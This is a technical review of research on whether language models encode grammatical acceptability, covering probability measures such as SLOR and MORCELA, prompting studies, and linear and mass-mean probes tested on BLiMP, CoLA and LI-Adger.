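No probability cut-off can perfectly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and the probabilities of all sentences cannot add up to more than 1. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

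This is a good answer to the cut-off test, since a model could fail that test whether or not it had learned the grammar. But it doesn't answer Katzir's broader claim. The derivation shows what text would look like if writers followed a grammar and occasionally made mistakes, not whether a network trained on that text would separate grammar from likelihood internally.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from the formula and test them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. They use GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a small GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 for Chinese.

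Hu and colleagues first predict that the probabilities of the good and bad sentences should correlate across minimal pairs, because the two sentences of a pair share a message. If probability depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same probability, close to zero. They found a strong correlation in both languages, and it was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. This test is easy to pass because the sentences in a pair share most of their words, so their probabilities would correlate even in a model based only on word frequency.

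Their second prediction bears more directly on acceptability because it involves human ratings. They assume that a rating reflects both how plausible the message is and how many errors separate the sentence from a correct wording. Within a minimal pair, plausibility cancels out, so the gaps in ratings and in log probability both reflect only the error. Pairs with a large gap in log probability should therefore also have a large gap in ratings.

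The English ratings were for example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ratings were for sentences from a syntax textbook. Some of the original pairs were badly matched. For example, one put a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck beside "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". So the researchers dropped roughly the quarter of pairs that differed most in wording. The gaps in probability correlated with the gaps in ratings.

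The correlation should also weaken as the two sentences become less alike in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may not have varied enough in similarity, that their measure of similarity may work less well in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different factors. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs before filtering, compared with 1,883 in English, so the missing trend is not strong evidence against the theory.

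Where the prediction succeeds, the result suggests that models' probabilities reflect how bad an error is as well as whether there is one. But this covers only part of acceptability, because comparing the sentences in a minimal pair cancels out plausibility. The result therefore cannot show that a model combines errors, plausibility and ease of processing into one measure, as people seem to.

The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in pairs. The researchers tested this only in English, on pooled sentences from BLiMP, CoLA, SyntaxGym and two other collections. They tried raw probability and four adjusted scores, and none gave an AUC above 0.75. On minimal pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

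The models do well on pairs but separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences poorly overall, which the theory allows for. Still, 80% is well short of the 100% that an ideal model would achieve on ideal pairs. Some of the shortfall may come from pairs with mismatched messages and some from gaps in the models' grammar, but we can't tell from the overall figure how much each contributes.

### Correcting for length and word frequency

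The adjusted scores are attempts to remove influences on probability that have little to do with grammar. Mean log probability deals with length by dividing by the number of tokens, N:

mean log probability = log P(s) / N

A sentence with a rare word still scores worse than the same sentence with a common one. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for that too:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / N

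Here U(s) is what the sentence's probability would be if each token appeared at its overall frequency in text, regardless of context. Take two sentences of five tokens that are identical except that one has a common name and the other a rare one:

| | log P(s), in bits | log U(s), in bits | Mean log probability | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | −30 | −50 | −6 | 4 |
| Rare name | −40 | −60 | −8 | 4 |

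The mean log probability is lower for the sentence with the rare name, whereas SLOR gives the sentences the same score. Hu and colleagues point out that SLOR measures how much, on average, the preceding context raises each token's log probability. A SLOR of 4 bits means that context makes a typical token 16 (2⁴) times as probable as it would be based on its overall frequency alone.

In their tests, mean log probability and SLOR separated the sentences best, though still not well. Neither measure can fully remove the effect of a sentence's meaning on its probability. "The table married the rain" has common words in a grammatical order, so SLOR has little to correct, but the sentence remains improbable because hardly anyone would say it.

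SLOR also assumes that every model needs the same correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested this with a more flexible score called MORCELA:

MORCELA = (log P(s) − β log U(s) + γ) / N

β sets the strength of the frequency correction, and γ adjusts the correction for length. If β is 1 and γ is 0, the score is the same as SLOR. The researchers chose the values that best predicted human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, then measured the correlation between scores and ratings on sentences left out of the fitting. They did this for eight sizes of Pythia models and for OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters.

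SLOR overcorrected for both word frequency and sentence length. The best β was always below 1, and it tended to be lower in larger models, which are better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical is rare in general but may be predictable in an article about chemistry, so if a model uses context well, its scores need less correction for frequency. The best γ was always positive, which means that dividing by length alone favours long sentences too much.

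For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with human ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than raw log probability's. The published figures imply correlations of roughly 0.33 for raw log probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA. MORCELA's correlation is still well below the 0.86 correlation between the ratings of two random halves of the human raters.

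A poor result with raw probability or SLOR may therefore understate how much a model's probabilities reveal about acceptability. Hu and colleagues used the standard form of SLOR, and a correction fitted to each model might have raised their AUCs. But MORCELA uses human ratings to set its weights, so its success shows that researchers can extract information about acceptability from probabilities, but not whether the model does so too.

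### Asking the model

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two GPT-3 models and an early version of ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, from eight areas of grammar such as the order of adjectives and the use of words like "ever". They asked each model about each sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 answers.

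The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The newer GPT-3 model answered "yes" to 89% of all questions, and its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. When the researchers repeated a question, the models changed their answer roughly one time in five. The 80 people who took the same test were more consistent and far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences.

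Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that prompting is not a substitute for measuring probabilities. To say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must have learned what "grammatical" means and must answer truthfully, and it can fail at either even if it has learned the grammar. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has never encountered the word "grammatical", which could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer.

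In 2024, Hu, Levy and three co-authors re-examined the study by Dentella and colleagues by comparing probabilities within minimal pairs, and reported that the models performed at or near the maximum. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, applied the cut-off test to the same probabilities. The best cut-offs were right 60% and 58% of the time for the two GPT-3 models, almost the same as the 59% and 56% the models scored when asked for judgements. These similar scores don't necessarily mean that the models are bad at grammar, because differences in what the sentences say can make a cut-off less accurate and a habit of saying "yes" can skew the models' answers.

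The low scores were also specific to early models. Hu and her co-authors found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered more accurately than the human participants. Leivada and colleagues suspect that these models may have seen the test sentences online, and object that the scoring was too generous to some odd replies. Even so, the 2022 and 2023 results are not a reason to think that current models can't judge grammar when asked.

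A model that correctly answers whether a sentence is acceptable might be consulting an internal signal of how well-formed the sentence is, or it might be applying what it has learned from grammar books and online discussions of usage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested whether 21 open models can report on their own internal state. If a model can, its answers should predict its own string probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. Song found no evidence that they do, although both asking the models and comparing probabilities gave high accuracy on the tasks.

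This is a reason not to treat "yes, it is grammatical" as a readout of the model's internal state. But it doesn't rule out an internal acceptability signal, because the test uses string probability to measure the model's knowledge. A signal distinct from likelihood could guide the answers without making them better predictors of probability. And if two similar models had learned the same signal, neither model's answers would fit its own probabilities especially well.

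### What different networks could have in common

In Hu and colleagues' formula, g describes what the writer did and need not correspond to anything in the network. One model could have a general signal that makes a sentence 100 times less probable if it contains any kind of error. Another could have one detector for agreement errors and an unrelated one for misplaced "ever", each of which lowers the probability by the same factor. The two models would assign the same probability to every sentence with one of these errors. They would have the same minimal-pair accuracy, AUCs and SLOR scores, but only the first would have a general feature.

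Stated judgements provide slightly more information on this point. If a model reliably answers "no" both to "The cats annoys Tim" and to "The truck has ever tipped over", it must map two different errors to the same response somewhere between the sentence and the answer. But the question itself may cause this, since a model could combine the outputs of separate detectors when someone asks for a verdict and keep them apart when it is only predicting text.

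A model's hidden states may also distinguish good from bad sentences more sharply than its probabilities do, because the probabilities depend partly on how likely each message is. Wang and colleagues report that a probe on the hidden states separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did.

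## Can acceptability be read from a model's hidden states?

A small classifier can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using only a model's hidden states, often more accurately than the model's own probabilities can. Two 2026 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Li and Kim, showed this. Their labels mark grammaticality, so the results are only indirect evidence about acceptability. The evidence is also weaker if the classifiers could have relied on other differences between the sentences.

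### Training and testing a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method. Researchers run labelled sentences through a trained language model without changing the model, and record a hidden state for each sentence. They train a probe to predict the label from the hidden state, then test it on sentences that were not in its training data.

The usual choice is logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state h, plus a constant b:

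P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability the probe gives to the correct labels.

A probe can fit a small set of training sentences whatever their labels, so only its accuracy on new sentences counts as evidence. Even this accuracy can mislead if the new sentences come from the same source, because the same superficial cue may predict the labels in both sets.

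### Earlier probes and their shortcuts

Early studies came closer to acceptability in the broad sense. For *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), Kim, Patel and colleagues altered real sentences by swapping small words, such as "and" for "but", and asked crowdworkers whether the results were natural. "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" counted as unnatural because "but" suggests a contrast that isn't there. Four of their nine tasks used such judgements, and the other five tested inference. Networks that had first learned to predict text had the best average results across all nine. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) used CoLA for a similar purpose and annotated its sentences with finer grammatical features.

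In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved to minimal pairs. They trained separate probes on each of BLiMP's 67 sets, using GPT-2 XL's hidden states at the last token, and tested each probe on held-out sentences from the same set. GPT-2 XL gave better results than two older kinds of language representation. One of these, GloVe, gives every word a fixed vector, whatever the context. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words discards their order, yet probes on these averages had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 sets. A probe can therefore score well on some sets without any information about word order.

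An average of word vectors can't represent sentence structure, but it shows which words are present. BLiMP pairs "No boy knew fewer than six guys" with "No boy knew at most six guys", and a probe can tell sentences like these apart just by detecting "at most". He et al. excluded the 26 sets from their later analyses.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, demonstrated the same weakness without a probe. For each BLiMP set, they wrote a simple rule that ignored sentence structure, such as checking for a particular word. The rules gave the right answer 84% of the time on average and were perfect on 14 sets. Probes trained and tested on one BLiMP set at a time could likewise rely on a different trick for each of the 67 sets. Both 2026 studies avoid this by training the probe on one source of sentences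 and testing it on another.

### A probe for damaged text

Wang and colleagues didn't use linguists' examples for training at all. They took 50,000 sentences from *Wall Street Journal* text and Project Gutenberg books, and made a damaged copy of each in one of three ways:

| Damage | Original | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 1 to 5 random words | She bursts into tears and walks away. | She bursts into tears fringe and walks away. |
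| Delete 1 to 5 words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
| Shuffle 5 neighbouring tokens | Have you been reading Spencer? | you reading Spencer Have been? |

They labelled the originals grammatical and the copies ungrammatical. Some labels must be wrong, because deleting a word can leave a grammatical sentence. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the copies.

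They then trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at each sentence's last token. It minimises

−(average log probability of the correct label) + α × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to choose α and the best layer, which was usually in the middle of the network. They did not use the human-labelled test sets for either choice.

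The strength of this design is that it tests the probe on errors unlike those in its training data. An error like "The cats annoys Tim" doesn't look like a random insertion, deletion or shuffle, so a probe that could recognise only garbled text should do badly on BLiMP. The design's weakness is that random damage does more than break grammar. "She bursts into tears fringe" is also improbable and makes no sense, and the labels alone don't determine which of these properties the probe learns to track.

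### Results for six models

The researchers tested six base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models had 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and two came from each of the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The baseline was each model's mean log probability. The ranges below cover all six models, including the 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Mean log probability | Probe |
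|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 75% to 80% | 80% to 88% |

The CoLA result is the most impressive because CoLA's sentences are unpaired and varied. The probe's training data included no CoLA sentences and no sentences labelled by people.

With an AUC of 0.79, the probe still misranks about a fifth of random pairs of one good and one bad BLiMP sentence. Its advantage over probability also varies between models. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUC on BLiMP rises from 0.58 to 0.79. For OLMo-3-7B, it rises by only about 0.1, and on SyntaxGym the confidence intervals for the probe and for probability overlap.

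The SyntaxGym figures understate how well probability performs, because Wang and colleagues pooled the sentences and scored each one as a whole instead of comparing the critical words. Hu and colleagues' theory predicts that probability will do badly on pooled sentences.

The same theory helps make sense of the results for individual violation types:

| Violation type in BLiMP | Accuracy on pairs: probability | Accuracy on pairs: probe | AUC: probability | AUC: probe |
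|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("that chairs") | 91% to 93% | 90% to 99% | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Misplaced words like "ever" | 67% to 72% | 80% to 91% | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.70 to 0.81 |
| Reflexives ("Many girls insulted herself") | 98% to 99% | 90% to 98% | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Ellipsis | 82% to 89% | 71% to 78% | 0.59 to 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.69 |

Ellipsis means leaving out words that the reader can supply. A faulty example from BLiMP ends "Stacey cleans a few important", which keeps the adjective but omits the noun. On pairs of this type, probability scored 6 to 16 points higher than the probe in all six models. It also scored higher on reflexives in all six, though by less. But probability did not have a higher AUC than the probe on either type in any model.

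We would expect this if a sentence's topic affects its probe score less than it affects its probability, because pooling the sentences would then hurt the probe less.

Wang and colleagues also compared the probe with asking the model directly. They gave each model labelled examples followed by the test sentence, and checked whether "Yes" or "No" was more probable as the answer. The probe was more accurate for every model on all three test sets. These were base models, which have had no training in answering questions, so the result may not hold for chat models. The researchers suspect that the smaller models, which were close to chance on BLiMP, may simply be poor at learning from examples in a prompt.

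### Why use the difference between two averages?

Li and Kim subtracted one class average from the other, a method called mass-mean probing. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had proposed it in *The Geometry of Truth* to study whether models represent a statement as true. They argued that logistic regression can find a direction that classifies well but differs from the one along which the model represents the property.

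Suppose, for example, that a model has two-dimensional hidden states. It adds (2, 0) to the hidden state of a grammatical sentence and (−2, 0) to that of an ungrammatical one. It also adds (1, 2) if the sentence is about a person and (−1, −2) if it isn't. The four combinations are equally common.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Mass-mean score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, about a person | (3, 2) | 12 | 4 |
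| Grammatical, not about a person | (1, −2) | 4 | 4 |
| Ungrammatical, about a person | (−1, 2) | −4 | −4 |
| Ungrammatical, not about a person | (−3, −2) | −12 | −4 |

The grammatical sentences average (2, 0) and the ungrammatical ones (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (4, 0), exactly along the axis that the model uses for grammaticality. When the classes can be separated perfectly, logistic regression finds the direction with the widest gap between them. Here, that direction is (2, −1), up to scaling. It cancels out the information about people, so all the grammatical sentences get the same score.

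The cancelling makes logistic regression more accurate on some sentences. For example, if the signal for "about a person" is three times as strong in an ungrammatical sentence, its hidden state is (−2, 0) + 3 × (1, 2) = (1, 6). Its mass-mean score is 4 × 1 = 4, so the mass-mean probe wrongly classifies it as grammatical. Its logistic score is 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, so logistic regression correctly classifies it as ungrammatical. A mass-mean probe may therefore classify less accurately even though it better estimates the model's own direction.

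Marks and Tegmark also describe a correction for how the hidden states vary within each class. In this example, it would tilt the direction towards (2, −1). They recommend the correction only when the test sentences come from the same source as the sentences used to fit the direction, and Li and Kim don't use it.

Averaging does not correct for a badly chosen sample. If all the grammatical sentences used for fitting were about people and none of the ungrammatical ones were, the averages would be (3, 2) and (−3, −2), and the direction would be (6, 4). An ungrammatical sentence about a person, at (−1, 2), would then score 6 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 2 and be classified as grammatical. The grammatical and ungrammatical sentences used for fitting therefore need to be well matched in other respects, such as topic.

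In experiments on truth, Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but that changing hidden states along the mass-mean direction had more effect on the model's output. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reproduced some of the mass-mean interventions on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to within 0.03. These findings support the choice of method, but the result for truth may not hold for grammar.

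### Examples from linguists, tested on BLiMP

Li and Kim used LI-Adger for fitting, a collection of example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. According to Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, it covers 519 sentence types with eight sentences each. It is smaller than BLiMP but far more varied. People wrote the sentences by hand, made them plausible, and matched the vocabulary of the acceptable and unacceptable versions.

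LI-Adger also has human ratings, expressed as standard deviations above or below the average. "John tried to win" is rated 1.45, and the faulty "John tried himself to win" is rated −0.87. The labels and ratings don't always agree. "Sarah counted the change accurately" is labeled good and "Sarah accurately counted the change" bad, but their ratings are 1.23 and 1.21. A probe that learns from the labels is trained to put these two sentences in opposite classes, whereas an acceptability signal should score them about the same. Neither of the 2026 studies reports whether its probe's scores follow graded human ratings, which would be easy to check with LI-Adger.

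Li and Kim tested 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they:

1. drew 1,600 sentences from LI-Adger at random;
2. recorded the final layer's hidden state at the closing punctuation mark;
3. subtracted the average hidden state for that mark, so that the difference between a full stop and a question mark couldn't influence the result;
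4. computed the mass-mean direction and classified every BLiMP sentence by whether its score was above or below zero;
5. repeated the procedure 100 times with different samples.

They then did the same with randomly shuffled labels as a baseline. A probe "succeeds" on a BLiMP set if its average accuracy is significantly higher than the baseline's and the gap is at least 5 points. The researchers based this margin on probes fitted to the word before an error, where there is nothing yet to detect. Those probes scored within 2.62 points of the baseline.

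Success rates ranged from 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%) for the smallest Pythia model to 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. Larger models generally did better, and every model except the smallest succeeded on at least 27 sets.

These success rates measure how many violation types can be detected at all along a single direction, not how accurately the probes classify sentences. Shuffled labels give an accuracy of about 50%, so a probe that classifies 56% of a set's sentences correctly can count as a success. A model could therefore succeed on 94% of the sets and still misclassify a third of the sentences. Accuracy was about that low in a later experiment, where the English probes for the five models with the strongest signals averaged 66.6%.

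Li and Kim also compared the probe with probability on minimal pairs, by how often each scored the good sentence higher. The difference ranged from 13.4 points in favour of probability to 6.9 points in favour of the probe. Probability was clearly more accurate in small models, but the probe matched or beat it in larger ones. Some BLiMP sets favoured the probe in nearly every model and others favoured probability in nearly every model, so the two measures seem to pick up partly different information.

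Wang and colleagues' probe did better on pairs, matching or beating probability in all six of their models. Their smallest model had 1 billion parameters, so they didn't test the smaller sizes at which Li and Kim's probe did worst. They also trained on up to 80,000 sentences, compared with Li and Kim's 1,600, and chose the best layer. Li and Kim always used the last layer and deliberately kept the probe simple, because they wanted to know how much information one plain direction contains. Li and Kim's accuracies are better read as a lower limit on the information in the hidden states than as an estimate of it.

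### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test of whether a probe relies on memorisation. In their main example, the probe labelled each word with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The hidden states can't represent these invented categories, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its category. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

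| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network can learn almost any assignment of categories to words, so its score of 97.3% is much weaker evidence about the hidden states. This is a good reason for both 2026 studies to use linear probes.

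The control works because the same words appear in training and in the test. A probe that has memorised a category for "dog" in training can reuse it when "dog" appears in the test. Whole sentences rarely recur, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply the idea to properties of sentences. If we give each sentence a random label, even a powerful probe can't predict the labels of new sentences and will score about 50%.

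Li and Kim's shuffled labels provide a proper baseline for chance, but they break the link between the label and everything else in the sentence, including superficial cues. A probe that detected only the word "ever" could outperform this baseline as easily as one that detected bad grammar. A large gap between performance on real and shuffled labels therefore doesn't establish that a model encodes acceptability itself, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats such a gap as a sign that a model genuinely encodes the property being tested.

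A better control would leave the suspected shortcut intact and remove only the property of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for a different problem. Its probes predict whether transferring a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept position informative. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

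An equivalent control for grammar would shuffle labels only among sentences that share a critical word. If 90% of the training sentences with "ever" were labeled bad, 90% would still be labeled bad after the shuffle, so the control probe could still learn to associate "ever" with bad sentences. If the real probe were more accurate than this control, the difference would have to come from something other than the word itself.

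Neither study ran such a control, but both tested their probes on different material from what they were fitted on, which is a partial substitute. A shortcut would help only if it worked on both sets of material. Quirks of BLiMP's templates can't explain the results, because neither probe was fitted on BLiMP's labels. The difference between fitting and test material is larger in Wang and colleagues' study, since randomly damaged sentences resemble BLiMP's errors much less than LI-Adger's examples do. Linguists wrote both LI-Adger and BLiMP's templates with many of the same grammatical rules in mind, so Li and Kim's first experiment doesn't show that their probe works on unfamiliar violation types, which they test separately.

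Neither study ran averaged GloVe vectors through the two new transfer tests, an easy check that would show how much of the probes' success depends on vocabulary alone. These vectors did surprisingly well when He and colleagues trained and tested on the same BLiMP set. I expect them to do much worse on the transfer tests, because the words that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences differ between BLiMP sets, but no one appears to have reported the result.

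### Information that the model may not use

Even a perfectly controlled probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and co-authors in which a property had the same value throughout a network's training data, so it could not have helped with the network's task. Probes could still predict the property from the network's hidden states.

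*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found a similar gap for syntax. It tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using probes that reconstruct how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The probes' performance did not explain the models' performance on BLiMP. These probes looked for sentence structure rather than a general signal of grammaticality, so the result doesn't count directly against the 2026 findings, but it does show that researchers can't assume a link between what a probe extracts and how a model behaves. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim changed the hidden states to test for such a link.

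The direction a probe finds may also depend on the text around the sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth probes on bare statements with probes on the same statements after an instruction to judge whether they were correct. In the early and middle layers, the directions had little in common, and for simple factual statements they were almost at right angles. Both grammaticality studies used isolated sentences. If grammaticality directions also depend on context, the ones these studies found may not track grammaticality in running text, where the effect that inspired the 2023 conjecture appeared.

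## Is there one signal for all kinds of violation, or one for each?

A probe that detects agreement errors may have learned only about agreement. To find out, researchers test it on a different type of violation, ideally using sentences that share no words or templates with those used to fit it. Success on this test is called transfer. Transfer is the main test of abstraction because a probe that has learned only about agreement could pass easier tests, such as beating a baseline with shuffled labels or detecting agreement errors in new sentences.

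Each probe should also be fitted on only one type of violation, since a probe fitted on a mixed dataset such as LI-Adger could add up the outputs of separate detectors for different types.

### Forty sets of errors, crossed with each other

Li and Kim's second experiment meets this condition. They took the 40 BLiMP sets in which annotators had marked the word where the bad sentence goes wrong. They fitted a mass-mean probe on each set and tested it on all 40, using held-out sentences when the two sets were the same. This gave 1,600 combinations for each of 25 models, and they ran all of them at three positions in the sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", the positions are:

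- "dogs", the word before the error, where nothing is wrong yet;
- "likes", the error itself;
- the full stop.

As before, a probe counted as successful if it scored at least 5 points higher than with shuffled labels. Before the error, the probes' results were indistinguishable from noise. Every model had some successful probes both at the error and at the full stop, so a model registers the problem as soon as it appears. More combinations succeeded at the full stop, but the successful probes were more accurate at the error.

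At the full stop, the success rate ranged from 7.8% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and model size accounted for 59% of the variation. Li and Kim report an average of 55.9% for the experiment.

They then removed all combinations in which both sets belonged to the same violation type, and separately compared accuracy within and across types:

| Position | Fall in success rate without same-type combinations | Extra accuracy when the types match |
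|---|---|---|
| At the error | 4.1 points (1.6 to 5.3) | 14.0 points (6.1 to 18.3) |
| At the full stop | 2.2 points (−0.2 to 5.7) | 6.6 points (2.1 to 11.0) |

The ranges show the variation between models. Li and Kim conclude that the signal is general across violation types because the drops in the middle column are small.

Those falls make the signal look more general than it is. By Li and Kim's classification, only 212 of the 1,600 combinations (13%) pair two sets of the same type, so removing them could not change the overall success rate much. The 4.1-point fall at the error implies that same-type probes succeeded there about 31 percentage points more often than cross-type ones, and the 2.2-point fall at the full stop implies a gap of about 17 points. If the 55.9% average refers to the full stop, roughly 70% of same-type probes succeeded there, compared with 54% of cross-type ones.

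The conclusion still holds for the best models. Sixteen of the 40 sets involve some form of agreement, and transfer between these is less surprising. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that different kinds of agreement rely on overlapping parts of a model. But even if every same-type combination and every combination of two agreement sets succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B, about 93% of the remaining combinations must also have succeeded, which could not happen if the model used separate detectors with nothing in common.

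The experiment's 40 sets also omit ellipsis and filler-gap constructions, in which a word like "who" stands in for a missing object later in the sentence.

### Similar errors or similar sentences?

Sets of the same violation type tend to have similar sentences as well as similar errors. The similarity between sentences could explain why probes do better within a type, and also some of the transfer between types. Li and Kim therefore compared the grammatical sentences of each pair of sets by their distribution of lengths, the share of distinct words they have in common, and the model's hidden states. They compared hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

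They then fitted a regression to the accuracies:

accuracy = baseline + a × length difference + b × word overlap + c × hidden-state similarity + adjustment for the model + remainder

All three similarity terms had significant effects. After Li and Kim removed them, the remaining accuracy was still well above the shuffled-label baseline, and the pattern of successes barely changed. Accuracy was also still higher within a violation type than across types. Surface similarity therefore accounts for only a small part of either result.

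The regression treats all words alike, however, although a few matter much more than the rest. BLiMP has sets on the agreement of reflexives ("Many girls insulted herself") and other sets on where a reflexive may appear at all. A probe could link "herself" with bad sentences in both, even if the sets shared few other words. This is less of a concern at the word where the error occurs, because Li and Kim subtracted the average hidden state for each token before fitting, which removes most of what identifies the word. At the full stop, they could subtract only the average for the full stop, so traces of earlier words may remain.

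### From damaged text to BLiMP and back

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between two very different sources of bad sentences. They tested their damaged-text probe on BLiMP, and they also trained a probe on BLiMP and tested it on the damaged text.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged text | BLiMP | 0.71 to 0.79 | 80% to 88% |
| BLiMP | Damaged text | 0.97 to 0.98 | 99% |

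The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that damaged text is easier to recognise. A BLiMP error is often a single wrong ending, whereas the damage can involve five random words. Even if both kinds of error shared exactly the same signal, it would detect damaged sentences more accurately than BLiMP errors, because the damage would move each sentence further along it. The 0.98 is therefore not evidence that training on BLiMP produces a more general direction than training on damaged text.

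The BLiMP probe's success also doesn't show that the model has a single signal. The probe learned from 67 sets at once, so it may combine separate detectors for different mistakes. These would catch many randomly damaged sentences, because random damage often creates ordinary errors. For example, deleting "not" can leave "ever" without the word it needs, and inserting a plural noun can break agreement. But to reach an AUC of 0.97, the combined detectors would have to catch nearly all of the damaged sentences, which seems difficult if each one responds only to a particular mistake.

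The opposite direction is harder and more informative, because random damage doesn't target any one rule. In all six models, the probe trained on damaged text scored above chance on each of BLiMP's 12 violation types, including the two missing from Li and Kim's experiment:

| Violation type | AUC of the probe trained on damaged text |
|---|---|
| Irregular forms ("Anna broken the plate") | 0.85 to 0.92 |
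| Subject-verb agreement | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Verbs with the wrong kind of subject or object | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Filler-gap constructions | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Questions formed from places that don't allow them | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Quantifiers ("No boy knew at most six guys") | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Ellipsis | 0.63 to 0.69 |

The probe does best when a word has the wrong form for its surroundings and worst when the error depends on the structure or logic of the whole sentence. This unevenness could come from a single signal that responds less to subtle errors. It could also come from several related signals, if training on randomly damaged sentences made the probe better at detecting some of them than others.

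### Evidence of specialisation

Other researchers have looked for specialised parts of a model instead of a common direction. In a 2025 study described by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, Xufeng Duan and co-authors gave each unit in a model (roughly, one number in its internal state) a selectivity index. The index is high if the unit's activity separates good from bad sentences much better for one violation type than for others. The researchers followed the most selective units through training. Switching these units off made the models worse at predicting grammatical sentences.

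This shows that some units specialise and that the model relies on them. But the index is designed to find specialised units, so a unit that responded equally to every kind of error would get a low score, even though it would be an ideal general detector. A direction can also be spread across hundreds of units without being prominent in any of them, so a model can have both specialised units and a general direction.

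Even a violation type that linguists treat as one thing can involve several mechanisms. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* compares seven filler-gap constructions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", and eight environments that allow "any" or "ever", such as questions and sentences with "no". The study tests which parts of the model matter by copying the activity of one part from one sentence into the processing of another and measuring the change in the next-word prediction. The same few attention heads mattered in all seven filler-gap constructions, but the parts that mattered for "any" and "ever" varied with the environment.

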